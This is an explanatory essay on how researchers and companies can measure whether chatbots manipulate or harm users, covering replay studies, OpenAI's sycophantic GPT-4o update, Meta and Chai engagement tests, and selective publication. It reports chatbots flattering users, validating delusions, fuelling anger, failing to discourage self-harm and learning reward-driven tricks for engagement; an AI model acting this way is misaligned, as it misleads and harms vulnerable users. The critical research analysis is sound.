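|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relational, such as romantic interest | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | below 1% |

GPT-4o wrote about 64% of the original replies, yet it did far better on the rerun. The share of delusional replies fell by 70.6 percentage points from the original transcripts to GPT-5.4, and the rerun of GPT-4o accounts for 35.9 of those points. About half of the apparent progress therefore appears without a newer model, though the other half is still a large improvement.

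Moore and colleagues expected such a gap because they had deliberately chosen harmful conversations. They also suggest a more worrying reason, that the original chatbots may have had other instructions or memory of earlier chats, which the replay left out. If those features made the replies worse, replays underestimate how bad replies are in real products.

Short excerpts may also understate how often the models fail. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before the excerpt, the models failed to discourage self-harm after a suicidal message 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Someone who has been talking to a chatbot for months could have exchanged many more messages than that.

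Replay results also go out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the same interface in mid-August and again in early October, and found that the models' behaviour had changed dramatically.

A replay can't show what the user would have done next. For example, the original chatbot might have told the person in the inheritance dispute that the brother had planned everything, and the person might have written back, "I knew it." If a new model replies in the replay that there may be an innocent explanation, the next message in the transcript is still "I knew it", which no longer makes sense. The real person might have calmed down, argued until the model changed its answer, or asked a different chatbot.

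Some researchers use simulated users to fill this gap. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) replaced one worrying chatbot reply with a safer one and continued a simulated conversation from each version. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the safer version, and the difference lasted for all five further exchanges. This suggests that a chatbot's early replies affect its later ones. It doesn't show how a real user would have reacted, because the user's side of the conversation was simulated.

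### OpenAI and MIT pair logs with a trial

To study ChatGPT's effects on people, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined an analysis of its logs with a randomised trial. Phang and colleagues report on both parts, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full.

Software applied about 36 million classifications to more than 3 million logged conversations. The researchers compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users, and 4,076 people from the two groups answered a survey. The heavy users' conversations triggered every emotional classifier more often, and the pet-name classifier more than twice as often. Their survey answers differed only slightly from the other group's, though, and just a minority in each group considered ChatGPT a friend.

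The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months. For most of those active on at least 14 days, emotional content stayed level or declined. It increased for a small group, but the logs couldn't show why.

The team recruited 2,539 American adults for the trial and offered them $100 to complete it. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation. One version used text, one had a formal and distant voice, and one had a voice with instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others received an impersonal topic or could talk about anything.

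The outcomes were loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), time with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. The table shows differences in points at the end of the trial. The figures for the two voices compare each with text, adjusted for time spent with the chatbot.

| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice | One standard deviation more daily use |
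|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

These differences are all statistically significant but small. Voice users did slightly better than text users, although the advantage faded with longer daily use, especially for the neutral voice. Participants with personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but 0.06 points less dependent. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but the researchers found no clear sign that its users did the same.

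The last column is less reliable than the others because participants decided for themselves how long to chat beyond the daily minimum. The link between heavy use and dependence could therefore have arisen as it did in the invented example. People who had less contact with others at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). The researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores, which helps, but other factors could still make someone both talk longer and feel worse.

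### Three weaknesses of the trial

Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits (39%) finished the trial and met its conditions. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if different kinds of people leave each one. The finishing groups were similar in size, with an average of 109 people and a minimum of 99, but that doesn't show that the same kinds of people remained in each.

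Some exclusion rules also depended on how participants used the chatbot. Fang and colleagues dropped people who skipped the daily task for three days in a row, wrote too few messages or did not stick to their assigned mode. Only people in the voice groups could break the last rule by switching, because they could still type, while the text groups had no access to voice mode. If people who needed comfort late at night preferred to type, the rule would have removed some of them from the voice groups and made voice look healthier.

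A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each group lost the same share of people, and that the engaging voice really did lower dependence by 0.11 points among those who finished. If it raised dependence by just 0.07 points among those who did not, the average effect on all recruits would be zero:

0.39 × (−0.11) + 0.61 × 0.07 ≈ 0

There is no evidence that this happened, but the researchers can't rule it out because they have no final scores for most of the relevant people.

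The second weakness is that every participant used a chatbot. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial can show whether one version of ChatGPT is better for people than another, but not whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier than having no chatbot, because all nine groups could have been harmed or helped to the same degree.

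The problem is worse for dependence and problematic use, which the researchers first measured after a week of chatting because the questions are about the chatbot's effects. If the engaging voice drew people in during the first few days, the analysis would count part of that effect as their starting level.

The third weakness is the adjustment for time. Text users spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the chatbot, neutral-voice users 5.56 minutes and engaging-voice users 6.16 minutes. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the version probably caused much of this difference. An engaging voice could therefore make people more dependent by getting them to spend more time with the chatbot, and holding time constant removes that effect from the result. Suppose the voice lowers dependence by 0.11 points for a given amount of use, but the extra use it causes raises dependence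 by 0.08 points (an invented figure). Its full effect is then a reduction of only 0.03 points.

The adjustment also compares people who differ in more than whether they speak or type. Six minutes a day is typical for users of the engaging voice but high for people who type, so the text users in the comparison are unusually keen. If keen users are more prone to dependence, text will look worse than it is. The researchers also had to estimate time from the gaps between messages, which they acknowledge may undercount time spent typing.

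A cleaner analysis would compare the groups as the researchers assigned them, without adjusting for anything that happened afterwards. This would show a company choosing a voice for its product how that voice affects users overall, including through the extra minutes they spend with it.

The trial also included few people like the heavy users in the logs. Its participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. The most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic, so design may well affect who becomes a heavy user. Still, the study can't show whether ChatGPT affected the small group on the platform whose conversations grew more emotional. OpenAI would need to run an experiment that includes such people, with their consent, to find out.

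### Releases, outages and bans

When nobody has run an experiment, researchers can look for a change in access that users didn't choose. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) instead studied a change that users did choose, following 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The way these users expressed themselves changed when they switched, but they may have switched because they had a new kind of task, which could have changed their wording by itself.

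Companies sometimes give many people access to a feature on the same day. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses this date to study whether households that already used ChatGPT anonymously then used it more and ordinary search engines less. A household that starts using ChatGPT when a parent falls ill would change its other searches too, but illnesses don't cluster around OpenAI's release dates, so they are unlikely to explain a change that begins on one.

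Staggered releases are better still, because people who are waiting for a product can serve as a comparison group. Researchers usually analyse them with a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in the group with access − change in the group without it

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares 279,131 petitions from before and after a website launched an AI writing tool in some countries. It finds that the tool changed how people wrote their petitions but not how well the petitions did. Researchers who study only text therefore can't assume that a change in wording led to a change in outcomes.

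The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) describes a case where this assumption fails. The researchers wanted to know whether ChatGPT had drawn people away from Reddit communities that answer factual questions or from those that offer human support. Activity in the two kinds of community had begun to diverge before ChatGPT launched, and this earlier trend was about as large as the effects they were looking for. A simple before-and-after comparison could have led them to attribute the trend to ChatGPT.

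Researchers can also study what happens when an outage or ban takes away access to AI. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) uses 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study small investors, comparing trading in each stock during an outage with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses Italy's ban on ChatGPT, from 31 March to 28 April 2023, to compare Italian software developers with French or Portuguese ones. Investors and developers didn't choose these dates, so their own plans are unlikely to explain a sudden change in their behavior. But an outage of a few hours only shows what people do when they briefly lose a tool, because it can't undo what they came to believe over months of using it.

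*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) comes closest to studying influence on people's thinking. It tests whether WildChat users' ideas became less varied after updates to the GPT models, following the most active 1% of users and accounting for a gap of several months when GPT-4 was unavailable on the site. All six versions of the analysis pointed toward less variety, but only two were statistically significant. The six versions use much the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be. A narrower range of ideas is also not manipulation, and it could simply mean that people had settled on what they found the tool useful for.

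Natural experiments work best for things that someone already records, such as trades, searches and petitions. They work less well for private opinions, such as what people think of their brothers, because nobody keeps a daily record of those.

### Asking people afterwards

Companies can learn some of what a transcript leaves out by contacting users later. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after Claude has given them guidance, using Anthropic Interviewer, its tool for asking people about AI. It cites a UK AI Security Institute study that found people are very likely to follow an AI's guidance even when the stakes are high. An interviewer could learn whether the person in the inheritance dispute sent the angry letter, and whether the brother replied.

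This would supply Y(1), the outcome that logs often lack, but not Y(0). Users can say what they think they would have done without Claude, but they may not know. Participants in the experiment by Sabour's team found a manipulative chatbot about as helpful as a neutral one, so we can't rely on people to notice when something has steered them. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't. A user who has cut off their whole family on a chatbot's advice may be too ashamed to reply, or too convinced to see anything worth reporting.

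Follow-up surveys would be far more informative if they were combined with a staggered release. If Anthropic introduced a less sycophantic model in some regions a month early, it could ask users in every region at the end of that month whether they had a serious quarrel with a relative, what they did about it, and whether they are still in touch. If the regions were similar beforehand, the answers from users still waiting for the new model would show roughly what users who already had it would have done without it.

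## Can a company's A/B tests detect manipulation?

A company can assign versions of its chatbot to users at random, which gives it a comparison group without staggering the release by region. Large random groups contain roughly the same share of lonely people, for example, so any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the version.

The answer still depends on which outcome the company measures, usually ratings, preferences between answers or return visits. The person in the inheritance dispute may give a thumbs up and come back the next evening whether the chatbot gives them good advice or convinces them that nobody else understands them. An A/B test would count either case as a success. Users likewise gave above-average ratings to the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues' grader flagged. Return visits can also fall for a good reason,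 such as the siblings reconciling.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind involves GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) and a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025). The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous.

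OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether replies are correct and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

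Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which tracks ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts who chat with each model before launch said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it decided to trust the users' reactions.

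The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it began fully restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote that the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the version was known internally as HH, and that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's post confirms the favourable results but omits both details. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI says how large the gains were or how long the test ran.

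The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the formal review never included that discussion, but the decision is harder to excuse if the employees are right.

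The A/B test probably measured what it was supposed to, since users did like HH. The mistake was treating this as independent evidence that HH was better. OpenAI had partly relied on thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it, so a good result could simply mean that the training had worked.

Users noticed the flattery within days of the release. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". People could post such answers and see that others were getting them too. Participants in a small A/B test can't easily compare answers this way, and a few annoyed users make little difference to an average.

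An A/B test also can't detect manipulation that both versions have in common. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the reporters count GG among them. GG was probably also the comparison version in the A/B test, because it was the default at the time. If so, even a perfect measure of flattery would have shown only how much more HH flattered users than GG did.

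### Measuring flattery directly

A live A/B test can measure sycophancy as well as popularity. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports how often a new model was sycophantic in a random sample of its replies from early A/B tests. The rate was 69% lower than the latest GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052, or 64%, so the live and offline results roughly agree.

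This measurement is a clear improvement on asking whether people liked the model. If OpenAI had run it on HH in April, the company would probably have found the problem before the release. But it covers only what the chatbot wrote, not whether anyone came to believe something false. OpenAI also says emotional dependency is harder to measure, partly because it appears to be rare. The results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, come from offline tests except where noted.

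OpenAI also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. But commercial pressure to increase use has continued. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", but people may also return for other reasons.

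Some users' preferences conflicted strongly with OpenAI's safety work. When the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. Many objected that the newer model was cold. A satisfaction test among these users would favour GPT-4o, but it couldn't show whether the companion they had lost was helpful or harmful.

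### What other companies have tested on live users

Companies were testing chatbots for engagement on real users well before the GPT-4o update. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes tests on Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters and artificial friends. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and a second model, trained on past conversations, picked the one it scored as most engaging.

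The paper's summary reports conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in its results tables is 51%. In a 30-day test on new users, the best version had 30.3% more users active on the last day than the version without the second model. That gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10% of users to 13%. The paper still has placeholders such as "X%" in place of some results, which is a reason not to rely on its exact figures.

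The 30-day test compared three ways of training the second model:

| What the second model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in returning users. If two measures of engagement can differ this much, neither is a reliable proxy for what is good for the user. Conversation length also depends on factors other than content. Adding one second of delay to each reply shortened conversations by about 3%, so a manipulative version could look less engaging than an honest one just because it replied more slowly.

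Chai's follow-up paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), acknowledges that retention may not match what is truly of interest. It adds a second measure, the average time each visiting user spends on the app, which has the same weakness. Keeping people entertained is a reasonable goal for an entertainment app, but neither measure can distinguish users who stay for a gripping story from users who stay because a character makes them feel guilty for leaving.

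Meta has published more recent tests. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the company's assistant to earn more "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. They randomly gave users one of three versions. The version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them than the version without this training, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

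The paper's introduction says the training maintained helpfulness, but its detailed results show this version's helpfulness score falling by 16%. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Because people often give hearts at the end of a conversation, the chatbot learned to say goodbye for no reason, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This prompted people to leave, whereas the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested pressed them to stay. In Meta's case, the researchers found the problem by reading replies, while the number of hearts suggested that nothing was wrong.

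The newest published tests are in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026), which describes 15 generations of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each live test lasted seven days and typically gave each group 10% of the traffic. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much they used them.

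The depth figure isn't a fully randomised comparison, because Meta calculates it only for people who used the characters at all during the test. Suppose 100 people in the control group spend an average of 20 minutes each. A new version puts off 20 casual users, who would have spent five minutes each, and changes nothing for the other 80:

(100 × 20 − 20 × 5) / 80 = 23.75 minutes

Depth rises by 19% even though nobody spends more time. Breadth would fall in this example, but it rose in Meta's most successful tests, so this effect probably doesn't explain the gains. The example still shows how a company can lose the benefit of random assignment by choosing whom to count after the test has begun.

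Nie and colleagues found a weakness in user ratings similar to the one OpenAI described. In their data, users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. This reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. They used predicted thumbs-ups only as an extra score when selecting training examples, because of this and other biases and after one of their releases failed to increase engagement. They still judged each release mainly by engagement. The response measures they list include length, emoji use, preachiness and unnecessary refusals, but not flattery, false claims or any effect on the user's well-being.

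### How large would a test have to be?

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version makes severe reality distortion more common. Sharma and colleagues' classifier found it in 0.076% of Claude conversations, and the company wants to detect a rise to 0.10%. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of conversations in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

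Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. With p₁ = 0.00076 and p₂ = 0.001:

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.001758 / 0.00024² ≈ 240,000

The company would expect about 182 flagged conversations in one group and 240 in the other. The two groups together would need about 0.5% of one day's traffic on a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. A laboratory would have to recruit 480,000 people for one conversation each, nearly 50 times as many as took part in the large experiments by Akbulut's team. At $5 per person, this would cost $2.4 million.

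Random assignment also helps with grading errors. If the classifier makes the same mistakes in both groups, those mistakes can't create a difference between the groups, but they can make a real one harder to detect. Suppose half of the flags in the control group are false alarms. If true cases become about a third more common, as in the calculation above, total flags rise only from 0.076% to 0.088%, and the company needs about 890,000 conversations per group to detect the change. It also has to check that the classifier isn't simply reacting to the new version's style, such as more frequent exclamation marks.

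The formula assumes that conversations are independent, which they aren't if the same people have several. Someone who believes that the brother is plotting against them will probably bring it up again tomorrow, so a second conversation with that person adds less information than a conversation with someone new. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

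In this formula, m is the number of conversations per user and ρ measures how alike one user's conversations are, from 0 (no more alike than different users' conversations) to 1 (identical). With 20 conversations per user and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the company needs about 696,000 conversations per group, from 34,800 users. At this value of ρ, even an unlimited number of conversations with one user provides only as much information as ten independent conversations. The required number rises further if a few heavy users supply most of the conversations.

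Treating prompts from the same user as independent can change whether a published result is statistically significant. Han and colleagues analysed one million prompts per group this way. They found that the version with milder training received 9.7% more hearts, with a p-value of 0.034, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. If each user sent three prompts and the within-user correlation ρ was 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.053. The 28% gain from the stronger training would remain significant after much larger corrections.

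A test large enough to detect harm to the average user may still miss harm to a vulnerable minority. Suppose one user in 300 is vulnerable, and a new version raises the rate of serious harm among them from 2% to 3% while everyone else's rate stays at 0.07%. The overall rate rises by only 0.003 percentage points, and detecting this takes about 11 million users per group. If the company analyses vulnerable users separately, it needs about 3,800 of them per group, drawn from roughly 1.15 million users per group. The company must identify them before the test begins, since the new version could otherwise change who appears vulnerable.

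### A test that could detect manipulation

A suitable test would randomly assign users, rather than single conversations, to two versions that differ in one behaviour, such as how readily the chatbot agrees with accusations against absent people. HH differed from its predecessor in several ways, so comparing the two could show the combined effect of the changes but not the effect of the new reward signal alone. At least one version should also be as frank as the company can make it, because otherwise both groups might be misled to the same degree.

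The accuracy of users' beliefs is the outcome closest to manipulation and the hardest to measure. Nobody can verify what the brother really thinks, but the company could ask users related questions with known answers, such as what the law gives each child when there is no will. It could also ask for predictions, such as whether their brother will sue. If users of one version are much more confident that he will, but the brothers sue no more often, that version has probably made them overconfident.

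Regret needs time to appear, so the company should ask about decisions after perhaps one month and again after six. It should also ask people who have stopped using the chatbot, because those who quit in anger may be the ones it harmed most. Regret can't replace the questions about belief, as a person who still believes a falsehood has nothing to regret. The two have to be read together, alongside return visits:

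| Return visits | Accuracy of beliefs | Later regret | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Same or better | Same or lower | The version is more useful or more enjoyable |
| Up | Worse | Same | The version misleads people in a way they like and haven't noticed |
| Up | Same | Higher | The version pressures people into staying or into choices they don't stand by |
| Same | Worse | Same | The version misleads people, and an ordinary A/B test would miss it |

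Less accurate beliefs alone don't prove manipulation, because a chatbot can also simply be wrong about inheritance law. So the company would have to grade a sample of replies for tactics such as flattery, guilt or invented urgency, as OpenAI did for sycophancy with GPT-5. Evidence of manipulation would be strong if a version used these tactics more and its users also ended up with less accurate beliefs or more regret.

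To measure well-being, the company could use the loneliness and dependence questionnaires from the OpenAI and MIT trial, but give them before anyone receives the new version where possible. Engagement and well-being don't have to change together. In a trial of a nutrition chatbot, *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) found that people with the full set of AI features used the chatbot on significantly more days than the comparison group, but their changes in mood did not differ significantly.

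Detecting small changes in well-being also takes many survey responses. A difference of 0.05 standard deviations requires about 6,300 respondents per group, or 63,000 invitations per group if one person in ten replies. If users who feel attached to the chatbot are more likely to reply, and one version creates more attachment, the results will be skewed, and a larger sample won't fix that. Paying people to respond and reporting the response rate for each version would both help.

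Meta's tests last seven days, which is long enough to learn whether people like a chatbot's new personality. But someone who talks to it about a family dispute every evening for four months could change their mind about their brother too gradually for a one-week test to detect.

### Consent

A test like this would track people's beliefs, regrets and loneliness for months, so they should be able to choose whether to take part. Phang and colleagues at OpenAI favour an opt-in rule for experiments on emotional well-being, and that rule applies particularly to experiments designed to detect psychological harm.

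It isn't clear which experiments this rule covers. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't mention asking users in the A/B test for consent, although a chatbot that validates doubts and fuels anger can clearly affect emotional well-being. If the rule applies only when researchers *measure* well-being, a company can avoid asking for consent by not looking for harm, which leaves the stricter requirement to companies that do look.

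Requiring consent for every A/B test could backfire too, because companies might release new versions to everyone at once with no comparison group. HH reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days, and a longer test on a small group would have exposed fewer of them. The need for explicit consent could sensibly depend on how much risk or intrusion the research adds. Counting flattering replies in an ordinary test adds little, so it would be enough for the company to tell users that it runs such tests. Following up with users about their private lives, or giving them a version that the company expects to be more manipulative, should require explicit consent.

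A company can measure the effect of flattery by comparing its current chatbot with one it has trained to flatter less, so in most cases it doesn't need to build a more manipulative version. If the franker version turns out better, the company can give it to everyone.

OpenAI has said it will sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase before a launch, for users who want to give direct feedback. This would solve part of the consent problem, but testing on enthusiasts who volunteer may miss harm to other users. The bias could also run the other way, since people with lower well-being were more willing to donate their chats in the Character.AI study. If the company assigns versions only after people agree, the comparison among volunteers is still fair, though the result may not hold for other users.

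People also need to understand what they are agreeing to. The Decoder reports that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. Someone who picks the kinder of two answers may not expect the choice to make the chatbot kinder to everyone. But telling participants that a study is about flattery could put them on their guard and hide the effect. A consent form could say that the versions differ in conversational style and that the study looks for possible harms, and participants could get a full explanation when the study ends.

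A company would probably have enough participants. If 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users agreed to take part, each of two groups would have four million people, more than enough for the separate analysis of vulnerable users described above. But a person in the middle of a psychotic episode may be unable to give meaningful consent, and a responsible company would leave such people out. To assess the risk to them, it would have to grade what the chatbot writes and draw on what it learns from less vulnerable volunteers.

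## Which findings do companies publish, and which stay inside?

A company that ran the test described above could keep the result to itself. The public knows that HH brought users back more often only because OpenAI employees told reporters. Outsiders' knowledge of chatbots depends on which questions companies study, which measures they use, which results they release, and when they release them. Any of these choices can bias the public record even if every published number is accurate.

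### Questions nobody asked

A company's choice of what to study is the hardest to check, because a study that was never done leaves no document to leak. When disturbing ChatGPT conversations began to spread in early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

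OpenAI employees argued in memos about emotional manipulation in 2020, when users of Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology, were falling in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Yet OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects emotional well-being came only after it introduced a more humanlike voice in May 2024.

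There may be an innocent explanation, since ChatGPT was released only in late 2022 and the company was growing very fast. The public record would look the same whether or not the explanation is innocent. If nobody studies whether a chatbot turns relatives against each other, the person in the inheritance dispute will appear in the company's figures as a satisfied daily user.

### Measures that leave out the harm

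A company can study the right question but be unable to answer it with the measure it uses. One example comes from social media. In August 2026, several states took Meta to trial over harm to young users. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* that a former Meta data scientist told the jury about a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default. The company rejected it because of the effect on core metrics.

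Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected in court to the emphasis on how few people used the optional reminder, according to the Associated Press article *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). He had a point, because low use could mean that teenagers don't want the reminder or that they never found the setting. But neither usage nor core metrics can show whether it helps them. Measuring teenagers' sleep or mood with the reminder on and off would have been more informative.

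AI companies have also been selective about what they publish. Meta published engagement figures for its AI characters but none on users' well-being. OpenAI reported how much bad responses had decreased but not how common they were.

### Accurate reports can add up to a false picture

Suppose a company compares two versions of its chatbot in ten equally large groups of users, each interested in a different topic. It counts how many people in each group come to believe something false about someone they know. With the new version, this number falls by 1 per 1,000 users for each of six practical topics, such as coding and travel. For each of four personal topics, such as family and relationships, it rises by 6 per 1,000. The average change is:

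(6 × (−1) + 4 × 6) / 10 = +1.8 per 1,000 users

If the company publishes only the six practical results, every report is correct, but the new version looks safer even though it misleads more people overall. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, the personal results might be waiting for legal review because they are more sensitive.

Random variation gives a company even more room to choose. Suppose that a new version really does make users more dependent, by 0.05 standard deviations, and the company runs 20 separate surveys with 800 respondents per group. Each result will typically miss the true value by about 0.05 in one direction or the other. On average, the five lowest of 20 such results lie 1.21 of these typical errors below the truth, so if the company publishes only those five, they will show:

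0.05 − 1.21 × 0.05 ≈ −0.01

Readers would see a slight fall in dependence. The average of all 20 surveys would be close to the true rise, with a typical error of 0.011, so the company would have strong evidence of harm in its own files.

### When the results come out

Delay can distort the record even if a company eventually publishes everything. Suppose it produces one favourable and one unfavourable result each month, and releases the favourable ones after one month and the others after nine. By the end of the first year, the public has seen eleven favourable results and three unfavourable ones. The unfavourable results also describe older models, which the company can say it has already replaced.

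Timing matters when interpreting OpenAI's figures on distress. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's safety team took the sample after GPT-5 became the default model in August 2025. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusions. OpenAI published the results in October, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* covered both the results and whether an updated model would protect users.

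The published rates therefore describe the period after the safer model arrived. OpenAI has published no comparable figure for the spring, when GPT-4o was flattering users, and may not have one, because it wasn't tracking the problem then. Companies have good reasons to announce a problem together with its remedy, but readers then can't tell how bad the problem was before.

### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study, code-named Project Mercury, of what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others, according to internal documents quoted in a court filing. The filing says that Meta then stopped the work without publishing the results, and that Meta told Congress it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

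The public learned of this five years later, in November 2025, from a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other companies. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, quotes an unnamed staff researcher as writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these quotations. The underlying documents were not public at the time, and Meta had asked the court to strike them, objecting that the plaintiffs wanted to unseal too much.

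Meta says it stopped the study, called Mercury, because the method was flawed. Fast Company quotes Meta's communications director, Andy Stone, as saying the study found that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. In his view, this matched published research and showed nothing about Facebook's actual effect. Legal Reader reports that Stone also described Mercury as a pilot designed to overcome such expectations, and said it ended because it failed to do so.

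Meta's scientific objection is reasonable, because people know whether they have given up Facebook and may report feeling better if they expect to. But a flaw in the method is a reason to publish a result with a warning. Outsiders could assess Meta's argument much more easily if they could see the design and compare participants who expected a benefit with those who didn't. Even if the study was flawed, withholding it was selective if Meta would have continued it or published the result had people felt worse without Facebook. The filing can't show whether Meta would have done so.

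Mercury is evidence about a social media company, so any conclusion about AI companies rests on analogy. The analogy is reasonable in some respects, because chatbot companies also hold private data on users' behaviour and gain from frequent use, and Meta runs chatbots too. Mercury supports the claim that a company can keep a result of this kind from the public for years, but it can't show how often AI companies do so, or whether OpenAI or Anthropic has ever done it.

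### Why researchers left OpenAI

The closest reports about an AI company concern economic research. In late 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees left over this, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Wired story, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

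One of them was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that in a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". He had also co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, a staff page from METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator that now employs him. The economic team therefore worked with the same kind of data that a study of manipulation would need.

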